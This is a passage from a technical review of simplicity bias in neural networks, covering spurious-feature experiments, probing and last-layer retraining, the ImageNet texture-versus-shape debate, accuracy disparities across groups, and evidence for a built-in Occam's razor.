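| Training examples | Fixed steps: training accuracy | Fixed steps: test accuracy | Scaled steps: training accuracy | Scaled steps: test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
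| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed number of steps, the network memorised the smallest dataset and could not fit even the training examples in the largest. With more steps, the largest dataset gave perfect results. The fully connected networks did not show this reversal. With ten times as much data under a fixed budget, the longest string they could reliably learn rose from 16 bits to 22.

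Adding data without training for longer could therefore delay the switch to a complex feature that the extra data would otherwise favour. The effect may be smaller for images. A network learning parity has no partly correct rule to refine, and Paren suggests that similar effects are most likely in tabular or structured data.

Qiu and colleagues measured how much a competing feature delays learning, also on strings of bits. In their datasets, the core feature always gives the label, and a simpler spurious feature agrees with the label in a chosen share of examples. They trained small networks on a continual supply of fresh examples and counted the epochs needed to learn the core feature. Learning was slower when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay.

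Strengthening the correlation barely changed the delay up to a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the spurious feature's gradient exceeds the core feature's only above a certain correlation, a condition similar to the one Fazla and Hashemi derived for the start of training. Even when the features agreed in 99% of examples, the networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, as Marty and colleagues' formula predicts for unlimited data.

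### The same feature in different networks

How hard a rule is to learn also depends on the network. In Paren's experiments, transformers handled noisy features better than fully connected networks did, but handled long features worse. However, the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) varies the network more directly, on a task similar to Colored MNIST. The experiment uses two-layer fully connected networks with several activation functions, and a multiplier changes how irregular the networks' functions are before training. Networks that started with simple functions learned to use the colour. Digit accuracy was highest at an intermediate level of irregularity and fell beyond it. The paper's explanation is that networks do best on a feature whose complexity matches that of their initial functions.

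Shah and colleagues found that changing the activation function or the scale of the initial weights made no difference on their data. But they tried a more conventional range of settings, and their simple feature left no errors for a complex one to correct.

### Near ties and random seeds

When two features are almost equally easy to learn and equally reliable, chance could decide which one a network relies on, because the random seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training images. The squared-weight model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how large a difference between the features chance can overcome.

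In that model, a feature of strength *s* has a weight *u* that grows as u₀e^(2sg). Suppose two features have strengths 1.1 and 1, and both weights start at 0.01. When the stronger feature's weight reaches 1, it has grown 100-fold, and the weaker feature's weight has grown about 66-fold. The weaker feature would contribute equally if its weight had started about 1.6 times as high. With strengths of 2 and 1, it would have to start about 14 times as high. Two random initial weights often differ by a factor of 1.6 but seldom by a factor of 14. In a wide network, many units respond to each feature, so these differences should partly average out.

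When all the slabs were equally complex, the members of Shah and colleagues' ensembles learned different ones, which is some evidence that the random seed affects which feature a network learns when the features are equally complex. But a single network can also use both features in that case. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a write-up of research from 2023, describes an experiment with images that combine a handwritten digit with a pattern. Both indicate the same label from 0 to 9, and the researchers made the two tasks roughly equal in complexity. The network learned both at similar rates, and its loss rose when the researchers moved its weights in a direction that disabled either one.

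According to the write-up, the second feature remained useful because it could remove much of the error left by the first. Suppose each feature identifies the label with certainty in 90% of images and leaves the network guessing among ten labels in the rest. With one feature, the average loss is about 0.23. If the hard images for one feature are unrelated to those for the other, only 1% are hard for both, and using both features reduces the loss to about 0.023. A slab that separates the classes perfectly leaves no error for other slabs to remove, which may be why each of Shah and colleagues' networks used only a few.

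The random seed should also matter less if one feature is easier to decode before training starts. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks given two equally predictive features usually favoured the one that a linear classifier could decode more easily from the untrained network. If the architecture makes colour easier to decode than shape under almost any initial weights, the network will favour colour with nearly every seed.

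The image experiments in this section mostly report averages, over ten runs for Hermann and colleagues, five for Wolff and Wolff, and between three and ten for Marty and colleagues. These averages cannot show how often networks trained from different seeds favor different features. An average bias near zero could come from ten networks that each use both features, or from five that use one and five that use the other. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to narrow the gap between two features in steps and record which features each network uses.

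## Whether the more complex feature is learned but not used

A network that classifies collages by the digit may still have learned about the vehicle. Suppose two activations carry all the information in its last hidden layer. One is 8 for a zero and −8 for a one, and the other is 1 for a car and −1 for a truck. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0.01, the logit for a zero above a car is 8.01, and replacing the car with a truck lowers it to 7.99. The network barely relies on the vehicle, but the vehicle is fully decodable, because a separate classifier can identify it every time from the second activation alone.

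Shah and colleagues' shuffling test can't distinguish this network from one with no information about vehicles. A developer could repair this network by changing two weights, whereas one without the information would need new training.

Researchers have to train the separate classifier, often called a *probe*, on collages that pair digits and vehicles at random, because on ordinary collages the probe could predict the vehicle from the digit.

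### The untrained network as a baseline

A high decoding score does not prove that training taught the network anything, because even a network with random weights preserves information about the image. Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), measured how well a probe could identify features from untrained networks. Each image in their main dataset shows a single object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A probe identified the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network. It was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but well above chance for both.

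Another set of images showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A probe on the same layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter with over 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 4.3%. So a score of 60% after training would mean the network had learned nothing about that letter, and 40% would mean training had made the letter harder for the probe to identify.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to predict one feature while the others varied independently of it. That feature became easier to decode than in the untrained network, unless its decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. The others became harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance.

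### When the second feature is redundant

Hermann and Lampinen then made two features redundant, for example by pairing each shape with its own colour. After training, one feature was always much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, which was also the order in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature was harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly, so "learned but not used" is the wrong description of that feature.

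The results differed when only one feature predicted the label perfectly and another matched it in some of the images. The perfect predictor always became more decodable. The other feature's decodability stayed at or below its untrained level for most match rates and rose slightly above it when the match rate reached 90%.

Hermann and Lampinen switched from images to 32-bit strings to test an easy, less predictive feature against a hard, more predictive one. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from one half of the string. The hard feature, in the other half, required an exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did from 50% to 100%. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

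Linear probes could recover the hard feature only from the networks that relied on it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Single input bits from the hard half could be decoded with about 80% accuracy even when the hard feature did not predict the label, so the networks had kept information about those bits without computing the feature from them.

The small training set may explain much of this. In Marty and colleagues' description-length account, a rule that is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47. Over 256 examples, the difference is only about 65 bits, so a network should prefer the more accurate XOR rule only if it takes at most about 65 more bits to describe than the other rule.

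### When the network needs both features

Competition for one label cannot fully explain these imbalances, because they also appear when a network has to predict every feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* describes networks with a separate output for each of several independent features. In the basic experiment, the easy feature is the value of one input bit, and the hard feature is whether the sum of four other bits is odd. The networks learned to predict both perfectly on new examples.

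The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more, and its share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one, long after the output for the easy feature had become perfect. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which the activations varied most, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

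Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The researchers attribute the rest partly to the number of ways to build a hard feature from simpler operations, because a network can spread its activations over several intermediate steps. The bias is common, but some combinations of dropout and optimiser slightly reversed it by the end of training, and the ResNets that came to favour shape over colour are another exception.

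These networks relied completely on a feature that explained little of the variance in their activations. A plot of a network's main directions of variation could therefore miss a feature that the network depends on. When the researchers changed the activations directly, it took a smaller change to flip the hard output than to flip the easy one. A weakly represented feature may thus be more fragile even when the network uses it correctly.

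### When the simple feature has exceptions

In the networks with separate outputs, learning the easy feature could not reduce the error on the hard one. With a single label, it can remove much of that error. How much depends on the fraction of examples on which the two features agree, which Qiu and colleagues call λ. In their parity and staircase datasets, λ is also how often the spurious feature predicts the label correctly.

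They calculate how much the spurious feature slows down the core one. Suppose part of the network has learned the spurious feature and gives the best answer available from it alone, which is a probability of λ for the label it indicates. The rest of the network has learned nothing yet. In the λ of examples where the features agree, the wrong label gets probability 1 − λ, and in the others it gets probability λ. Each group then contributes λ(1 − λ) to the gradient for the core feature, a total of 2λ(1 − λ). Without a correlation the total would be ½, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of

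$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

| Agreement λ | Gradient for the core feature, relative to no correlation | Exceptions in 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 500 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

This reduction starts earlier when the spurious feature is simpler, which fits the longer delays that Qiu and colleagues measured. At 99%, the networks learn the core feature at about a twenty-fifth of the normal speed, but the gradient does not vanish, so they could still learn it fully from a continual supply of new examples. With fixed sets of 20,000 parity examples, many networks never learned it well, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. The calculation assumes that the network has already split into two parts, so it describes the delay only after the network has learned the spurious feature.

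The hidden units in the two-layer networks did split roughly this way. Some developed large weights only on the spurious inputs and kept them. In others, the weights on those inputs didn't grow early in training, and large weights on the core inputs developed later. When the features were parity functions, the network fully learned the spurious feature before it made visible progress on the core one. With staircase functions, it learned both at once, which undermines debiasing methods that depend on separate phases.

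Qiu and colleagues looked for the same split in image networks by fitting one probe for the core feature and another for the spurious one, then counting the units with large weights in each. On Waterbirds, 135 units had large weights for the bird, 72 for the background and 6 for both. This small overlap is weaker evidence of a split than it looks, because two random selections of 135 and 72 from the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50's last hidden layer would share about 5. The overlaps for their version of the collages and for CelebA are also close to chance.

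Learning the core feature did not make the networks forget the spurious one. When λ was high, a probe could still decode the spurious feature after long training. When λ was about 60%, the spurious feature faded as the core one took over. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a network whose logit is the sum of a core contribution γ_c and a spurious contribution γ_s, which add up when the features agree and oppose each other when they do not. If φ turns a logit into a probability, the average loss is proportional to

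$$-\lambda\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)$$

At λ = 95%, the best spurious contribution is about 2.9 when the core feature contributes nothing. As the core contribution grows, the best value falls only by half, to about 1.5. (Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero, but minimising their formula gives half the starting value.) Standard training therefore favours some reliance on the background even in a network that recognises birds well.

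### Decoding the collages

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) applied the decoding test to collages like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a zero or a one. The bottom half showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version, and always determined the label. The top half agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on each version.

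At 100% agreement, worst-group accuracy was zero on all three tasks, as expected from Shah and colleagues' results. But a probe on the network's last convolutional layer could still distinguish sevens from nines and coats from dresses with high accuracy, though not cars from trucks. At 95% and 99% agreement, the probe did well on all three tasks and nearly matched the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

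Kirichenko and colleagues also tried blacking out the top half, but this test is less reliable. An image with no digit has few white pixels, as a one does, so the network may treat the black area as a one and ignore the rest. But they also report another baseline that they say confirms that the network's representation of the bottom half was more than trivial.

They ran a similar test on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the normal test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

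| Training images | Normal backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched birds recognised 94% of the worse group once the background was removed. But ImageNet contains many species of birds, so this result should be compared with that of the pretrained network before any training on Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues report that networks with random initial weights fail to learn the core feature of Waterbirds at all. Much of what the probes detect in the Waterbirds networks therefore probably came from ImageNet. The collage networks were not pretrained on ImageNet, so they are better evidence that ordinary training can learn a complex feature alongside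 a simple one.

### Retraining the last layer

If the core feature is already decodable, a developer can turn the probe into the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues call this Deep Feature Reweighting, and it has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the original images.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Assemble a small set of images in which every group is equally common. Kirichenko and colleagues keep all the images of the smallest group and a random sample of each of the others.
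4. Compute the frozen network's activations for these images and fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

They repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced sets and averaged the resulting weights. In each balanced set, the background carries no information about the label, so using it would not help the new layer classify the images.

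On Waterbirds, the 2022 paper reported that retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on common images. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network using a group label for every training image, had reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. Retraining the last layer needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

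In Qiu and colleagues' parity experiment with boolean networks, retraining the last layer raised its average weight on core units from 1.6 to 57 times its average weight on spurious units. When the retraining data kept the original correlation, the ratio rose only to 3.6.

Other researchers had found that a held-out set as unbalanced as the training set could also improve worst-group accuracy. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They first suspected that the activations of training examples had collapsed onto their class averages, which the majority groups would dominate, and that new examples would escape this collapse. Their measurements on two image and two text datasets, all standard, did not support this, because the collapse did not seem to happen within the usual number of epochs.

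The group balance of the held-out set explained the gains much better. Retraining did not improve on standard training when the groups were in the same proportions as in the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when they were better balanced. Two variants that seem to need no group labels balance the groups indirectly. One weights each held-out image by e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99, and images with low p come disproportionately from the rare groups.

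This result conflicts somewhat with Qiu and colleagues' finding that retraining on the original training data also made networks considerably more robust. The difference may be because Qiu and colleagues used a heavy penalty on the weights, while Hill and colleagues used none.

### The last layer's own preference for simple features

The new last layer can bring back the bias it is meant to remove. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate. With a very weak penalty, it tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. If the activations vary with variance s_k² along direction k, and v_k measures how much the classifier uses that direction, the quantity it minimises is

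$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{s_k^2}$$

A direction with 100 times the variance needs only a hundredth of the squared weight to have the same effect on a linear classifier's output. Simple features often account for most of the variance in a network's activations, so a linear classifier will tend to rely more on them even if it could decode the complex feature perfectly well.

*Whitening* removes the advantage that larger features have by rescaling and rotating the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. It needs no group labels. Holstege and colleagues tested it on 1,000 artificial examples in which a spurious feature was five times as large as the core one and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression relied mostly on the spurious feature and used random noise to fit the exceptions. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly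 perfect as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples. They also report better robustness on standard benchmarks, including when they combined whitening with Deep Feature Reweighting.

Whitening works less well as the correlation becomes stronger. With the values from this simulation, a theorem in the paper gives a contribution of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one. At 99% agreement, the contributions are 0.83 and 0.16, and they become equal as agreement approaches 100%. At 100%, the data contain no reason to prefer either feature, however the developer scales them. Whitening can also inflate directions that contain only noise, so Holstege and colleagues use an adjusted estimate of the variances.

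### What retraining cannot recover

A last layer computes weighted sums of the activations it receives, so if a zero above a car and a zero above a truck produce the same activations, every possible last layer gives them the same logit. Any rule that classifies more of the cars correctly will misclassify more of the trucks, so worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 50%. Balanced data and whitening do not help, because neither changes what the frozen layers compute. A developer would have to retrain earlier layers or start with a different network.

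The network may have learned the feature even if a new last layer fails to use it. The information may be in a form that only a nonlinear classifier can read, or the balanced set may be too small to reveal it. Hermann and Lampinen's nonlinear probes make the first explanation less likely for their XOR feature. If the new layer succeeds, the information is present, but without a baseline it could have come from pretraining or even from random weights.

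### Collecting easy pieces of several rules

The theories and experiments so far mostly treat each feature as a unit that a network either learns or neglects. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* proposes that a network instead learns pieces of rules, at each point adding whichever pieces are easiest to learn next and still reduce the loss. The network should then end up with many shallow rules operating in parallel, even where a single, more elegant rule would be shorter.

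The post compares two solutions with the same loss. One has two independent parts that each need 10 correct parameters, and the other has a single part that needs 15. The single part is simpler by that count, but the loss doesn't improve until all 15 are correct. If each parameter had two possible settings, finding the two small parts by trial and error would take at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 attempts, compared with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 for the single part. Gradient descent doesn't search by trial and error, but it also depends on partial progress.

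In the experiment with digits and patterns described earlier, the researchers also mapped how the loss changed as they moved the trained weights towards using only one feature. Each single-feature solution lay along a canyon in the loss that sloped down towards the point where the network used both features. If the canyons had been flat, a network that reached one could not have lowered its loss by moving further along it.

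A small transformer trained on modular addition gave more mixed evidence. It developed several redundant circuits that each supplied part of the answer, but these often formed two or three at a time, whereas a purely greedy search should have found them one by one.

The account predicts that networks will learn several features only when the features are similarly complex, as they were in the image experiment, so it does not contradict the collage results. It also suggests why decoding often only partly succeeds, since a network may have learned an easy part of the vehicle, such as a typical colour, without the rest. This would fit Tsoy and Konstantinov's collage network, from which a probe could identify the photograph's class only some of the time.

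### Correlation, data and training time

These results disagree mostly because the simple feature fails to predict the label more often in some experiments than in others. When it never fails, gradient starvation leaves the network with little more than what it learned early in training and what could already be detected with its initial weights. Telling sevens from nines is close enough in difficulty to telling zeros from ones that the network apparently learned it early enough, but telling cars from trucks took too long to learn.

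When the simple feature sometimes fails, a network learns the complex rule only if the exceptions are enough to teach it. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images of cars and trucks, so collages made from all of them at 99% agreement would include about 100 exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks learned the vehicles well at that level. Shah and colleagues' networks had about 4,000 examples that the noisy feature could not classify, yet appear to have memorised those examples. So the number of exceptions alone is a poor guide to whether a network will learn the complex rule. A convolutional network may need few images to learn what distinguishes a car from a truck, whereas a fully connected network has to find a 7-slab among randomly rotated inputs.

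A feature can become decodable before the network relies on it much. Qiu and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helped most early in training, when the core feature could already be partly decoded but the spurious one still largely determined the network's answers. With enough time and fresh exceptions to the spurious correlation, standard training closed most of that gap on its own. If training stops sooner, or the network has already memorised the exceptions, it will have learned the complex feature but will hardly use it.

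## Natural photographs and large pretrained models

Researchers can set how simple and how reliable each feature is in collages and strings of bits. But in a photograph of a cat, the fur, the outline, the colours and the sofa all carry some information about the label, and nobody knows in advance how much. Researchers who study photographs have therefore either made two cues contradict each other or removed one cue at a time. The two methods have led to opposite conclusions about whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture.

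### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The source pictures were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly. People saw an image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a bird, a boat or a clock. The researchers sorted the networks' answers into the same 16 categories.

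Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

One likely reason is that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs correctly from small details. The researchers tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only add up evidence from small patches. They also repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. The table shows how often the right class was among a network's five best guesses.

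| Training images → test images | ResNet-50 | BagNet, 9 × 9 pixel patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs → photographs | 92.9% | 70.0% |
| Photographs → repainted | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Repainted → repainted | 79.0% | 10.0% |
| Repainted → photographs | 82.6% | 10.9% |

When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. The architecture can therefore learn shape when texture is useless, just as Shah and colleagues' networks learned the slabs once the linear feature was gone. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images also did fairly well on photographs, but one trained on photographs did not do well on repainted images. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on photographs raised the accuracy of the network's first guess on ImageNet from 76.1% to 76.7%. The network trained only on repainted images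 was more accurate than the standard one on almost every type of distorted image except blurred ones.

### Removing a cue instead

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the conflicting images on several grounds. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more area than shape. The texture also carries colour and fragments of outline. Finally, the icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. Wolff and Wolff's experiment supports the objection about area, since masking the texture outside the object tripled a ResNet-50's share of shape answers.

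A network can also follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet not need texture to classify ordinary photographs. Suppose a network adds 2 to the logit of the class that the texture indicates and 1 to the logit of the class that the shape indicates. It will follow texture in every conflict, but erasing the texture from an ordinary photograph would not reduce its accuracy, because the shape alone would still give the right answer.

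Burgert and colleagues therefore took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and damaged one cue at a time. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the object's overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its smaller parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges weakens texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written names. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that each network and the human group kept.

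| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT (a vision transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
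| CLIP (a vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle does by far the most damage, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training can substantially reduce this reliance.

The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing leaves about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only about 18% of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have made texture look more important. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, which are about 37 pixels wide. Pieces of that size still contain a lot of information. A BagNet limited to 33 × 33 patches had the right class in its top five guesses for 86.4% of ImageNet photographs. So the basic ResNet-50 may have failed partly because the shuffled images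 looked so unfamiliar. Modern training recipes often cut or mask images in ways that resemble the shuffle, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, and this may explain some of the improvement.

The dispute is partly about definitions. The 2018 paper defines a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include small shapes, as in a picture of many bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of a bottle's neck as local shape. Both studies agree that the standard ResNet-50 depends little on the overall outline, since it kept 83% of its accuracy when the photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled. They also agree that it depends more on local detail than people do.

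Neither study measures whether the preferred cue is the simpler one. The cues that networks rely on also vary with the data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical and five aerial or satellite datasets and found that the medical networks depended more on colour and the aerial and satellite networks more on texture. Fields and residential areas are recognisable largely by their texture, so a network that uses texture there may just be using the most predictive feature.

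### Unequal accuracy in balanced data

A preference for what is easy could also do harm without any misleading feature. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compare groups of images rather than features. They train a separate network on each of two groups and call the gap between their test accuracies d̃. Then they train one network on both groups together and call the gap between its accuracies on the two groups *d*. The amplification factor is

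$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde{d}}$$

Suppose the separate networks score 95% and 80%, and the joint network scores 94% and 76%. The gap then grows from 15 to 18 points, and *k* is 1.2.

Their controlled experiments use CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In one, they combined an easy pair of classes (flowers and aquatic mammals) with a hard pair (medium-sized mammals and carnivores) into a single two-way task. The pairs were the same size, and knowing which pair an image came from did not help predict its label. A ResNet-18 learned to classify every training image correctly but remained less accurate on new images from the hard pair. Across 30 such tasks, its *k* was 1.19 ± 0.12. LeNet, a much older and smaller network, had a *k* of 0.84 ± 0.04, perhaps because it was too weak to do well even on the easy pairs.

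In the combined task, the network must also distinguish aquatic mammals from one of the two classes of land mammals, which neither pair required alone. This could widen the gap without any preference for easy images. FairFace, a dataset of faces, avoids the problem because the task is the same for every group. Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet-18 to sort faces into nine age brackets, with equal numbers of images and the same distribution of ages for each race annotation. The network was least accurate on faces annotated as black. In all but one comparison with another group, the gap after joint training was larger than predicted from separate training. For faces annotated as white, the gaps were smaller than predicted.

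They tried to correct this by adding more images annotated as black, about 1.6 times the original number, or by showing the network the existing ones twice as often. Both methods reduced the gap, but adding new images reduced it more. A balanced dataset is therefore not always the fairest one to train on.

The link to simplicity bias is less certain than the gaps themselves. Bell and Sagun call a group difficult if a network trained on it alone has low accuracy, but low accuracy could be due to blurry photographs or unclear ages as well as to a complex rule. They also penalised the network's gradients with respect to its inputs, with settings meant to favour either simpler or more complex functions. Every setting they tried brought *k* below 1. If a preference for simple functions caused the amplification, the settings that favoured simple functions should have made it worse.

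### The case for a built-in Occam's razor

Such harms have to be weighed against what the bias contributes to ordinary accuracy. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this contribution on a problem small enough to count the possibilities. Each input is a string of seven bits, so there are 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ ways to label them with 0 or 1. The network trains on 64 labelled inputs and has to predict the labels of the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ labellings fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

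The researchers first gave fully connected networks random weights, without training them, and recorded which labelling each one computed. They estimated a labelling's complexity *K* from how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list of 128 labels. With weights of ordinary size, the probability of a labelling *f* was roughly

$$P(f) \sim 2^{-K(f)}$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves the probability that a random network computes a particular labelling, but doubles the number of labellings. A random network is therefore about equally likely to compute a labelling of any complexity, whereas a randomly chosen labelling is nearly always complex.

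To weaken the bias, Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks and drew the weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest labellings were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but complex labellings are so numerous that these networks mostly computed complex ones. The weak version of the simplicity claim therefore held, but the strong version did not. After training, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors than those with the stronger bias when the true labelling was simple. Both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

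The training data further limit which labelling a network learns. A labelling that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs fits *m* random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, or roughly 0.1% for ε = 10% and *m* = 64. In an earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the researchers multiplied this probability by the probability that a random network computes a labelling of a given complexity. The result matched the main trends in what trained networks learned.

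*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds a theoretical argument that keeping a network's weights small already strongly favors algorithmic simplicity.

These experiments contain no feature that stops being reliable after training, so they explain accuracy only on new inputs that follow the same rule as the training set. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that Occam's razor is sensible in general but not for hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve the problems that interest machine learning researchers, so a simple solution that seems to work, even on held-out test data, is most likely a shortcut.

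### Letting training choose the activation function

If the architecture produces much of the bias, researchers should be able to change the architecture and see whether accuracy improves. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, which is usually ReLU. They represented it as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a new network with the current function, and an outer loop moved the points to improve the network's performance on held-out data. Because each round started from new random weights, the function could not adapt to one network.

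Teney and colleagues tested the method with three-layer fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar collections of small images, one of clothing and one of house numbers. Networks with the learned functions were hardly more accurate than networks with ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. When it started from a flat line, it produced wave-like functions very unlike ReLU that performed about as well. They take this to mean that ReLU is close to a local optimum for image classification. The wave-like functions are another optimum, so good accuracy on these images does not require a ReLU-like shape.

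When the networks had to output the class of the same images as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, however, the learned functions had a clear advantage, and networks that computed more complex functions tended to be more accurate. The learned functions also closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. How much simplicity helps therefore depends on the task as well as on the images.

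Teney and colleagues studied shortcuts using ten-class collages of digits and photographs. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. They then learned an activation function using validation collages in which the digit was random. Networks with this function relied more on the photograph but remained less accurate than a ReLU network trained on collages where only the photograph was informative.

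With enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the result depended on stopping early. The method also needs validation images in which the correlation is already broken, so a developer would have to know which feature to favour.

### Different tests favour different strengths of bias

Chang and colleagues looked for similar trade-offs in CLIP models. They strengthened the simplicity bias of the ResNet-50 version by smoothing its ReLU functions, then trained it further on CIFAR-10 or on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. A β of 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and lower values give smoother functions. CIFAR-10.1 is a second test set for the CIFAR-10 classes. PGD is an adversarial attack that uses the network's gradients to find small changes to an image that cause misclassification. The corruption score averages results over nine kinds of image damage,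 such as noise and blur, and the iWildCam column gives an F1 score on out-of-distribution images.

| β | CIFAR-10.1 | Under PGD attack | Corrupted images | iWildCam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 90.2% | 41.2% | 79.7% | 27.4 |
| 0.9 | 90.9% | 40.7% | 79.5% | 27.0 |
| 0.8 | 91.4% | 28.1% | 81.3% | 28.0 |
| 0.7 | 92.3% | 26.6% | 78.6% | not reported |

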